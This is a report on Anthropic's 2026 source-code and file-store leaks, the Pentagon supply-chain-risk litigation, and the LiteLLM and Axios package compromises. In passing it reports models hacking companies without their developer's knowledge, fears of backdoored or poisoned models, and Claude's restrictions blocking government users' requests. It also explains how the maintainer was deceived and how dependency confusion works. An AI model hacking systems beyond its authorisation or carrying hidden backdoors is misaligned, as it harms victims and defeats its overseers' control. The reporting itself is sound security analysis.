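It is unclear whether Anthropic published a technical review of either leak. Its known explanations are its statements to journalists and the posts by Cherny and his colleagues. These give the type of error in each case, but not which step failed, how long the file store had been open or how many people had downloaded from it. Anthropic was a private company in March 2026, so it did not have to file the reports on serious cybersecurity incidents that US regulators require of listed companies.

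A published review would have helped Anthropic's case. Blameless reviews build trust by giving a detailed account of what went wrong, and without that account outsiders cannot judge whether the new checks address the cause.

In September 2026 Anthropic did detail its response to other security matters. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a policy of not retaining their data. This monitoring covers how people use Claude and would not stop Anthropic from publishing its own files by mistake.

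Anthropic had to describe its risks more formally when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

One of Anthropic's warnings to investors concerned AI-written code. The company said its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. If those models behaved in unintended ways, it warned, they could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". Nolan adds that Anthropic saw a risk of losing visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude for software engineering.

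The warning qualifies Cherny's remedy, because each task that Anthropic hands from an engineer to Claude removes one chance of human error but adds to the work that a person or another program has to check. The warning concerns misbehaving models, not forgotten settings. It does not refer to the March leaks and is not evidence that AI caused either of them.

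## The leaks in Washington: the Pentagon dispute and questions from Congress

When the leaks happened, Anthropic was already in court over whether the US government could treat it as a security risk. Early in March 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had designated the company a supply-chain risk, the government's label for a supplier it considers a danger to its systems. A federal judge suspended the designation on 26 March, the day Fortune reported the open file store. A week later a member of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the Claude Code leak.

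The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude, though anyone who came across these stories together could easily have assumed the reason was poor security. The label is also unrelated to supply-chain attacks, in which hackers reach their victims through software the victims trust.

### The demand and the refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these models prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in two rulings, the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) of 26 March and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of 27 August.

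In autumn 2025, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered similar wording added to all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The department answered that the military, not a supplier, decides which lawful uses are acceptable.

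Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and never suggested that the models were insecure or compromised. The government did not dispute her account. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

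At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each relying on a different law. On 9 March it challenged one in Lin's court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

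The law at issue before Lin, section 3252, targets adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, secretly add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Congress passed it with counterfeit parts and malicious code in mind. Lin wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

### What the designation rested on

The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

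- Anthropic insisted on terms that constrained the department more than the law does.
- It had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later traced this to a meeting at which Anthropic said the department would have to call it for permission to cross one of its two limits.
- It had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

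Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, or supply a model with hidden biases or backdoors. These security concerns are about what Anthropic might do on purpose. Nothing in Lin's account of the memorandum suggests that Michael thought the company was careless with its own files.

The evidence for deliberate interference was weak. Anthropic told the court that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government's lawyers then relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's AI model. The department was auditing the Anthropic software it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

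Anthropic had passed earlier government checks. The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest level of federal cloud certification for unclassified work. Before 2 March 2026, the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic.

The March leaks could not have prompted Hegseth's determination, which he made more than three weeks before the first of them became public.

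### The injunction and the case since then

Lin's March ruling suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. Lin accepted that the department could stop buying Claude whenever it liked, but it had gone much further. Lin found that it had probably done so to punish Anthropic for criticising it in the press, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The file store is very unlikely to have influenced the ruling, which apparently came before Fortune's report. Anthropic's lawyers notified the D.C. Circuit of new legal authorities, presumably this ruling, at 10:08 p.m. that evening, and Fortune published at 10:25.

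The two courts have since ruled differently. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement law. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unless the full court intervenes, that designation stands and keeps Claude out of the department's systems, even though Lin found the other one unlawful.

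The judges disagreed about whether the department's reasons were good enough, but they described much the same reasons. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) records that in the order of 8 April, eight days after the second leak, the appeals judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. The September majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's political views.

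Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### Amodei's leaked memo

The government did use one earlier leak against Anthropic. On 4 March the news site The Information published what it said was a memo that Amodei had sent to employees on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties. Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the department had said about them "straight up lies". He also wrote that Anthropic was out of favour because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

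Michael cited the article in a declaration to the court on 17 March, and the government's lawyers continued to rely on it to argue that the department could not trust Anthropic. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that they faulted the company for letting the memo leak. In the August ruling, Lin noted that the 3 March determination did not refer to the memo and that the article was dated a day later. The same objection would apply more strongly to the leaks from late March.

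Commentators have counted Anthropic's leaks in different ways. Bloomberg called the Claude Code leak the company's second slip-up in a week, a count that includes the file store but not the memo. Others counted only the two exposures of Claude Code's source, in February 2025 and March 2026. The LessWrong speculation about a deliberate leaker did connect the source code leak with an internal memo, evidently this one.

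Counting the memo, Anthropic had three unwanted disclosures in four weeks. But the memo leaked differently from the other two. It came out through a news outlet, presumably because a recipient passed it on. Neither a private-by-default file store nor an automatic check on software packages would have prevented that.

### Gottheimer's letter

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and a leading House voice on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Amodei on 2 April. Axios, which received the letter exclusively, published the fullest public account of it in *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026).

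Gottheimer opened the letter by supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and said that blocking Claude from government contracts could set the US back in its AI race with China. Gottheimer's concern about the leak also came from Claude's importance to the US. He called Claude "a critical part of our national security operations" and argued that the US would lose its competitive edge if somebody replicated it.

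Gottheimer asked Anthropic to explain the source code leaks and why it had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols. The rollback he meant was probably version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had taken effect in February. He also asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use, and its exposure to further outside attacks.

The leak does not fully justify the fear of replication, because the source map contained the harness and not the model. The leak's relevance to the Pentagon also depends on which product the military used. Lin's rulings describe the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov models through partner companies and do not discuss the Claude Code package on npm.

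Some of Gottheimer's other concerns had little to do with the leak. According to Axios, the letter referred to a group backed by the Chinese Communist Party "hacking Claude" in 2025. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) had described that episode differently in its own letter to Amodei, saying that Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated Claude-based tools to automate much of an espionage campaign. Misuse of a product is a different problem from a company's failure to protect its own code.

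Gottheimer also urged Anthropic to stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from distilling its models, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. A company can do this with ordinary access to Claude, without the source code of Anthropic's tools.

The letter also drew, at least indirectly, on the first leak. Gottheimer worried that attackers would use Mythos, a model Anthropic did not announce until 7 April. He could ask about it by name on 2 April only because the file store had exposed it.

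Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. Its statement in the Axios article came two days earlier, on 31 March. Anthropic did respond to a later request from Gottheimer about Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. Gottheimer had asked the company to cancel the restrictions that the programme's confidentiality agreement placed on sharing information about software flaws. He welcomed the company's response in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, published by his office.

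### Whether the leaks made Anthropic a less trustworthy supplier

By August, the government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that the department could not trust the company. The leaks seem to support this argument. A military buyer has to rely on its supplier to be careful with work the buyer cannot inspect. Michael had warned of an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" in new versions of Claude, and version 2.1.88 of Claude Code did contain something Anthropic had not meant to ship.

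However, the department distrusted Anthropic's intentions, and the leaks are evidence about its competence. Accidentally publishing its own source code does not suggest that the company would sabotage a customer.

The argument is stronger if the adversary is a third party, such as a foreign intelligence service. A careless supplier could make it easier for such a service to tamper with its products, and section 3252 might be read broadly enough to cover that. But this does not appear among the government's arguments in Lin's rulings, and the March leaks exposed information without giving anyone a way to alter Claude. The department and outside cloud companies also test each new model before the military uses it, a check that the npm package did not go through.

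The leaks have no bearing on whether a company should be able to rule out lawful military uses of its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the designation on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He objected to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology", which would apply equally to a company with perfect security. Mowshowitz also treated the two stories separately, though he covered them in the same issue of his newsletter, and he welcomed a quiet week in the Pentagon dispute.

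The leaks would matter more in an ordinary purchasing decision. An official who doubted Anthropic's release process could have asked for changes or bought from another company without calling Anthropic a potential saboteur. Lin's rulings left the department free to take either step.

Parts of the government became more cooperative with Anthropic after the leaks. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports at around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Lin treated this cooperation as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Members of Congress made a related point in a statement from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, complaining that the US was building powerful cybersecurity tools and "blocking our own military from using them". The model that Anthropic had exposed by mistake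 therefore ended up helping its case, although Lin relied on the official announcement and later events, not the leaked draft.

### Official use of the leaks

Gottheimer's letter appears to be the only official document that cites the source code leak as a national security concern. No court filing or ruling in the Pentagon dispute is known to rely on either March leak.

The government's lawyers had five months between the leaks and Lin's August ruling to raise them. They did use other later news, citing articles from April and June about Anthropic's growing revenue to argue that the designation had not damaged its reputation. The rules of such cases partly explain why they left the leaks out. A court generally judges an agency's decision on the reasons and evidence the agency had at the time, so the department could not easily have used events of late March to justify a decision made on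 3 March.

Later inquiries and restrictions mostly concerned Anthropic's models. A House letter about software flaws found by AI, published by the Office of Rep. Latta, cites a report that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos in April. In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict Mythos and Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. The department gave no official explanation, according to a news article on the website of the Office of Rep. Liccardo. The controls were fully lifted on 30 June, according to a senators' letter from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026).

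On 10 August members of Congress wrote to Amodei about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. They asked for a detailed account, including any negligence (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic answered on 24 August. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar called the response "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of the questions.

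## Zvi Mowshowitz's reading: the leaks beside the Axios and LiteLLM compromises

In the last eight days of March 2026, while Anthropic was exposing its own files, outsiders planted malicious code in two software packages that many developers use: LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models, and Axios, a library for web requests that is unrelated to the news outlet. Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned the leaks and both compromises in the first few lines of the same newsletter, *AI #162: Visions of Mythos*.

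Mowshowitz's weekly issues consist largely of quotations from other people, followed by his comments. He thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and he uses Claude Code for his own programming. This issue has more than 30 sections, on topics ranging from tax returns to military drones, so two stories can appear close together even if he doesn't think they're connected.

### Where each event appears

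Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic "had some problem with leaks this week". He mentions the discovery of Mythos and the full leak of Claude Code's source, then adds: "Oh, and Axios was compromised, on the heels of LiteLLM." He writes that this seems to be getting much more common. He thinks defence still beats offence in most cases, but offence now gets "a lot more shots on goal".

After the opening, he separates the events again.

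| Event | Date in 2026 | Section of the post | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned versions of LiteLLM | 24 March | "Cyber Lack Of Security" | TeamPCP, a criminal group |
| Anthropic's open file store | Reported 26 March | "Mythos" | Anthropic |
| Claude Code source leak | Released 30 March, announced 31 March | "In Other AI News", and one line in "Cyber Lack Of Security" | Anthropic |
| Poisoned versions of the Axios library | 31 March (UTC) | "Cyber Lack Of Security" | UNC1069, a suspected North Korean group |
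| Theft of Cisco's source code | Reported the same week | "Cyber Lack Of Security" | Intruders using credentials stolen through TeamPCP's campaign |

The remark about shots on goal follows from the two compromised packages and makes sense only for them, since nobody attacked Anthropic in March. In the opening, Mowshowitz therefore claims only that the leaks and the attacks were security news from about the same time, and that the attacks were part of a trend.

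### LiteLLM: an attack that began with a security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application send requests to models from several AI companies. It needs an access key for each company, so a computer that runs it often holds many valuable keys. LiteLLM is downloaded 3.4 million times a day, according to the security company Trend Micro's report on the attack, *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*.

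The attackers first compromised Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. In late February somebody stole an access token from Trivy's automated build system. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began to replace its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub plug-in to code that stole passwords and keys. The plug-in then ran its scan and produced normal results.

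LiteLLM used Trivy in its own release process. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, list three weaknesses that let attackers exploit this. The process did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up the compromised one. Every step ran in the same environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were permanently stored there, where the scanner could read them.

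At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. The malicious code in the first version ran when somebody started LiteLLM's proxy server. The second version also added a file that Python executes every time it starts, so malicious code ran even if the victim never used LiteLLM.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for database passwords and keys to servers and cloud accounts, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. Trend Micro reports that the code also looked for access keys for AI models and cryptocurrency wallets, and that it included a backdoor that checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes.

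A bug exposed the attack by making the malware start so many processes that computers ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found the malware while testing a plug-in for the code editor Cursor that had automatically installed LiteLLM. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the malicious release to PyPI.

LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the poisoned versions after about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro says it took about three hours. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check whether they were affected, and that wider window is a safer guide for users than either estimate.

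### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to help produce training data for AI models. Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a series of updates for the SANS Internet Storm Center, that on 31 March Mercor became the first organisation to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM attack had led to a breach of its systems. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected.

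The extortion gang Lapsus$ claims much more than Mercor has confirmed. It says it took about four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a user database, video interviews and identity documents. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, writes that it was not clear how the gang obtained the data, and that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claims. TechCrunch found that samples the gang published appeared to include Slack messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

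Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach may have exposed some customers' datasets and information about their secret AI projects. If those reports are right and Anthropic was affected, the LiteLLM attack exposed some of Anthropic's secrets through a supplier. That would be a much closer connection than the one in Mowshowitz's opening, which is only about timing.

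### The Axios library: a fake company and a false update

The Axios library has 101 million downloads a week, according to Willison's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026). Attackers compromised it by deceiving its lead maintainer, who later described the deception in a public post-mortem. Solar Designer (2026) copied much of that account into a message to oss-security, an open-source security mailing list.

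About two weeks before the attack, somebody posing as a company's founder contacted the maintainer. The attackers had cloned the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with LinkedIn posts in its channels and members who appeared to include the company's staff and other open-source developers. Then they arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. Assuming it was related to Teams, they installed the update, which was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. The attackers used it to get the maintainer's npm login.

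The attackers needed to change very little in the Axios library. On 30 March they published a separate package, plain-crypto-js, whose name imitates the legitimate crypto-js. At 00:21 UTC on 31 March (8:21 p.m. Eastern time on 30 March), they released Axios version 1.14.1 with plain-crypto-js as a new dependency, which npm fetches along with Axios. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) identifies this dependency as the carrier of the malware. The attackers released a second poisoned version, 0.30.4, at around 01:00 UTC.

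Users noticed almost at once and reported the problem on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another contributor pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the poisoned versions at 03:15 and plain-crypto-js at 03:29. Most warnings give the window as 00:21 to 03:29 UTC, which runs until the removal of plain-crypto-js, but the poisoned library itself was available for just under three hours.

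Researchers quickly attributed the attack to North Korea. Hartman reports that Elastic Security Labs found similarities between the malware for Apple computers and a tool that the security company Mandiant attributes to UNC1069, and that Google's threat intelligence team confirmed the North Korean link. On 1 April, Hartman still considered it possible that the npm login was among the credentials TeamPCP had stolen. The post-mortem has since identified the maintainer's own computer as the source, so there is no longer a known link between the LiteLLM and Axios attackers.

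### Is offence getting more chances?

"Once is coincidence, twice is suspicious," Mowshowitz writes of the two compromises. The incidents do not point to a single culprit, but his argument does not depend on there being one. He argues that even if defenders stop 99 of every 100 attacks, ten times as many attacks will still produce ten times as many successful ones.

TeamPCP's campaign fits this better than Mowshowitz's two examples suggest. Between 19 and 27 March, the group compromised Trivy, products of the security company Checkmarx, LiteLLM, the Python package of the communications company Telnyx, and dozens of smaller npm packages. It used credentials stolen from one victim to get into the next, so each success gave it more chances to attack. In an 8 April update, Hartman cites a Mandiant estimate that attackers had got into the cloud software environments of more than 1,000 companies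 or services.

One bad fortnight is weak evidence of a trend. Mowshowitz gives no figures for earlier months or years, and Hartman found no reports of further packages compromised in the TeamPCP campaign between 27 March and 8 April.

The role of AI is even less clear. In the same section, Mowshowitz recommends a talk by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who showed AI models finding and exploiting unknown flaws in important software, including a bug that had been in the Linux kernel since 2003. Mowshowitz thinks defenders may keep up in well-maintained projects such as Linux, but he knows of no plan for the many programs that nobody maintains carefully.

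The attackers in both March compromises had the credentials to publish new versions of LiteLLM and the Axios library, so they did not need an unknown flaw in either. Both packages were popular and actively maintained. AI could have helped the attackers deceive the Axios maintainer, who compared the deception to a UNC1069 campaign that Google had described as using AI for social engineering. But in the account as Solar Designer quotes it, the maintainer does not mention AI or explain how the attackers cloned the founder's likeness.

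The evidence for Mowshowitz's other claim, that defence usually wins, is mixed. Defenders removed both sets of poisoned packages within hours, but in LiteLLM's case this was partly because of a bug in the attackers' code. Removing a package also does not recover the passwords it has already stolen.

### Claude Code among the "thefts"

Near the end of his cybersecurity section, Mowshowitz writes, "We also have two source code thefts this week." He says Claude Code's source code "leaked" and Cisco's was "also stolen".

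Attackers do appear to have stolen from Cisco, which makes networking equipment. SC Media's *Trivy supply chain intrusion reportedly compromises Cisco source code* summarises a BleepingComputer report based on a source close to the matter. The attackers used a malicious GitHub plug-in from the Trivy compromise to enter the systems where Cisco develops and builds its software, and took data and credentials from dozens of devices. Hartman adds that they copied more than 300 private repositories, including code for unreleased products and some belonging to customers such as banks and US government agencies.

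A gang called ShinyHunters then tried to extort Cisco, setting a deadline of about 3 April. By 8 April the gang had not published the data, and Cisco had made no public statement about the gang's claim. ShinyHunters also claimed to have more than three million customer records, but nobody had independently verified this.

The Cisco theft and the LiteLLM compromise both trace back to the poisoned version of Trivy, a connection that Mowshowitz does not draw. The Claude Code leak was different because Anthropic itself published the source code on npm, so nobody had to steal anything to read it.

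Mowshowitz knew this, since elsewhere in the same post he attributes both of Anthropic's leaks to human error and jokes about insufficient use of Claude. "Thefts" looks like loose wording in a line that joins two pieces of news about source code, but readers who took it literally would misunderstand what Anthropic had to fix.

The remedies for the Axios and LiteLLM compromises show how they differ from the leaks. Mowshowitz passes on advice from Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, to set npm to refuse any version less than seven days old. That setting would have blocked both poisoned versions of the Axios library, which were available for only hours. LiteLLM planned a similar waiting period for its own dependencies, along with separate environments for each step of a release, credentials that expire quickly, and signatures that let users check where a release came from.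 Willison notes that the Axios project had an open proposal to let only its automated release process publish to npm.

All of these measures guard against the wrong person publishing a package, or against users installing it too soon. None would have removed the source map from Claude Code, which Anthropic published itself. Anthropic already had a basic control on who could publish. The package settings for version 2.1.41, an earlier release of Claude Code, include a script that stops with the message "Direct publishing is not allowed" unless the release workflow has authorised the release. The script does not check what is in the package.

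A better reason to group these stories than the word "thefts" is that all of them except the open file store involved a weakness in how developers build and publish software, though Mowshowitz does not make this argument. The weak point was a poisoned scanner in an automated process for LiteLLM and Cisco, a maintainer's stolen login for the Axios library, and a manual step for Claude Code. A single failure of this kind can send a mistake or malware to many people within minutes.

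### Could installing Claude Code bring in the poisoned library?

Several reports described a direct link between the source code leak and the attack on the Axios library. The Hacker News warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on 31 March might also have received the trojan, and advised users to switch to a safe version and replace their passwords and keys. InfoQ explained that the risk arose because Claude Code "depends on axios".

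The warning was sensible on the morning of the attack, but the evidence is now strongly against it. It rests on a confusion between two ways a program can depend on a library. Some packages list the library as a dependency, and npm fetches a copy during installation, usually the newest version the package permits. A user who installed such a package during the window could have received the poisoned version. Other packages already contain a copy that the developer merged into the program before release, so npm doesn't fetch one.

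Claude Code belongs to the second kind. Tianzhou (2026), in *The 65 Open Source Packages That Power Claude Code*, counted at least 57 places where the leaked source code imports the Axios library. But Anthropic bundles its code and libraries together before release, and Tianzhou concluded that users were "likely safe".

Anthropic's package settings for version 2.1.41 support this. The list of ordinary dependencies is empty, and the only optional ones are components of an image-processing library. Those settings belong to an earlier release than the one that leaked, but later evidence suggests that nothing important changed:

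- Oak Ridge National Laboratory hosts a copy of a public collection of software packages that includes Claude Code. When the collection moved from version 2.1.87 to 2.1.88, the changes ORNL's copy records in the lock file, the list of everything npm should fetch, were to the version number alone.
- *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* found that version 2.1.92, released a few days after the leak, still contained the program as a single merged file of about 13 megabytes.

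The copy of the Axios library inside Claude Code version 2.1.88 could not have been poisoned, because Anthropic published that version at 22:36 UTC on 30 March, about an hour and three-quarters before the first malicious version of Axios existed. The separate edition of Claude Code that does not need npm was published half an hour earlier, at 22:06. Anthropic's next release came out at 23:32 UTC on 31 March, some 20 hours after npm had removed the poisoned versions. Anybody who installed the newest Claude Code while the poisoned versions were on npm received a package containing Anthropic's source code and, in all likelihood, a clean copy of Axios.

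Tianzhou points out that Anthropic's own build systems could still have been exposed, since they fetch the library from npm and would have received the malware if they did so while the poisoned version was available. There is no public evidence that this happened. A developer who used Claude Code that night to install packages for another project could also have picked up the poisoned library, as could anyone who ran npm by hand.

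People who tried to build Claude Code from the leaked source would have had to fetch the Axios library themselves. They were mostly too late to be harmed, because Chaofan Shou announced the leak at 08:23 UTC, about five hours after the poisoned versions were no longer available.

### The leak as bait

The leak did help attackers in another way, by sending thousands of people to GitHub to look for copies of the code posted by strangers. The security company Zscaler found altered versions of Claude Code that contained backdoors, data stealers and cryptocurrency miners. One repository that claimed to offer the leaked source tricked visitors into running an installer for Vidar, which steals information, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer.

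Criminals were using this method before the leak. The Hacker News notes that the security company Huntress had detected a similar campaign earlier in March. People who searched for a Windows version of OpenClaw, an AI agent, ended up at fake installers on GitHub that contained the same two programs. Anthropic's mistake gave criminals a more attractive label for malware they were already distributing. The malware endangered people looking for the leaked code, not customers who installed Claude Code from Anthropic.

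Another apparent trap was probably harmless. Claude Code's source refers to some packages by Anthropic's internal names, such as "color-diff-napi" and "url-handler-napi". If such a name is unclaimed on npm, an outsider can register it, and when somebody builds the leaked code, npm may fetch the outsider's package instead of the missing internal one. This is called dependency confusion.

Soon after the leak, a user named "pacifier136" registered five of these names on npm. The packages were empty, but the security researcher Clément Dumas warned that such attacks begin this way, since the owner could add malicious code later. The Hacker News initially attributed the packages to attackers. In an update on 3 April, it added that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names to keep anyone else from using them.

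## Isolated mistakes or a pattern?

Anthropic described the March leaks as two separate mistakes. Many critics saw a pattern instead. Some thought the leaks had a common cause, some that Anthropic had failed to learn from an earlier leak, and some that it had more accidents than a careful company should. The second view has the strongest evidence, because Claude Code's source code had already leaked in February 2025. A few people suspected that someone was leaking on purpose.

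### What the March leaks had in common

The two leaks had no known technical connection, and closing one opening would have done nothing about the other.

The two systems did share a design weakness. Files stayed confidential only if someone remembered to act, and nothing alerted anyone to the omission. Security engineers prefer systems in which a forgotten step leaves the file private. That mistake does little harm and is soon noticed, for example when an image fails to appear on a web page.

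The ordinary precautions against publishing a source map differ in this respect. With npm, listing the files to include is safer than listing the files to leave out, because unexpected files are then left out by default. A source map can still be published if it sits inside a folder on the list. InfoQ also suggests running "npm pack --dry-run", which shows what a package would contain without publishing it, but this helps only if somebody runs the command and reads the result.

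*Anthropic Did It Again* (2026), an article in the newsletter AI Frankly, attributes both leaks to "the boring infrastructure nobody audited" rather than to the models, and asks whether Anthropic's operational discipline matches the sophistication of its products. The leaks did come from infrastructure, but "nobody audited" is a guess. Anthropic held security certifications that required audits, although an auditor who checks a company's procedures would not necessarily look at the privacy setting of each draft.

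It is still reasonable to guess that staff gave the blog's file store and the package of user software less attention, since neither holds model weights, which get the strictest controls in Anthropic's published security plans. But most companies guard their most valuable property more closely than their websites. This would explain why such leaks happen at all, not show that Anthropic is worse than others at preventing them.

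### The first Claude Code leak

Anthropic released Claude Code as an early version for testing on 24 February 2025, and its source code was exposed the same month. Nolan writes that the exposure showed how the tool worked and connected to Anthropic's internal systems.

The code leaked the same way as in 2026. According to *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, a post by a pseudonymous developer (CodePawl, 2026), the npm package contained source maps. Anthropic hurried to withdraw the package and clear npm's stored copies, but someone recovered the map from the undo history of a text editor that still had the file open. Anthropic also had public copies of the code taken down.

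Anthropic has not publicly described any change to its release process after the first leak. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*, which relies on the media platform Odaily, reports that Anthropic removed the old version from npm and deleted the source map. Both measures dealt with code that had already leaked.

Anthropic must have had some way of keeping source maps out of its packages, because it published new versions for a year and the only confirmed leaks came at the start and end of that period. Whether this was a setting, the manual step that Boris Cherny later said had gone wrong, or both, it did not reliably stop a package that contained a map. An automatic check would have been an obvious precaution after February 2025, and Cherny's promise of more automation in 2026 suggests that the team had not automated enough.

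The source code leaks form a pattern of repeated failure, since they involved the same product, registry and kind of file. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same setting failed both times, because Anthropic may have rebuilt its release process in between. A rebuild would excuse the engineers more than the company, which knew from experience what a source map could expose.

A low error rate would be a weak defence. The two leaks were about 400 days apart. If Anthropic published a new version every two days on average, it made about 200 releases in that time, and two faulty ones would be 1%. Many software teams could accept that rate for ordinary bugs, which they can fix in the next version, but a new version cannot undo a leak once strangers have copied the code.

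Some accounts include a third leak. CodePawl lists one in about September 2025, and InfoQ described the March exposure as "reportedly the third instance of this class of error". CodePawl gives no version number or other evidence for the September leak. Axios, NDTV and Nolan mention only one earlier exposure. Two is the better count until somebody produces the file or identifies the release.

Repeated mistakes may also have exposed the files in the store. At least three of them were apparently not meant for the public. If staff had to mark each file private, someone failed to do so for each of these. Anthropic's phrase "human error in the CMS configuration" could instead mean a single wrong setting for the whole store, but the professionals who examined the files for Fortune thought the company had forgotten to restrict particular documents.

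### Comparison with other companies

Leaks of this kind are common in the technology industry. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) gives examples from Apple, Google and Tesla, and from two games companies, Epic Games and Nintendo. Pre-release images and other material from the two companies' games have leaked through staging servers, where developers test pages before launch, and content delivery networks, which hold copies of files so that users can download them quickly. Nolan considers these systems similar to Anthropic's file store.

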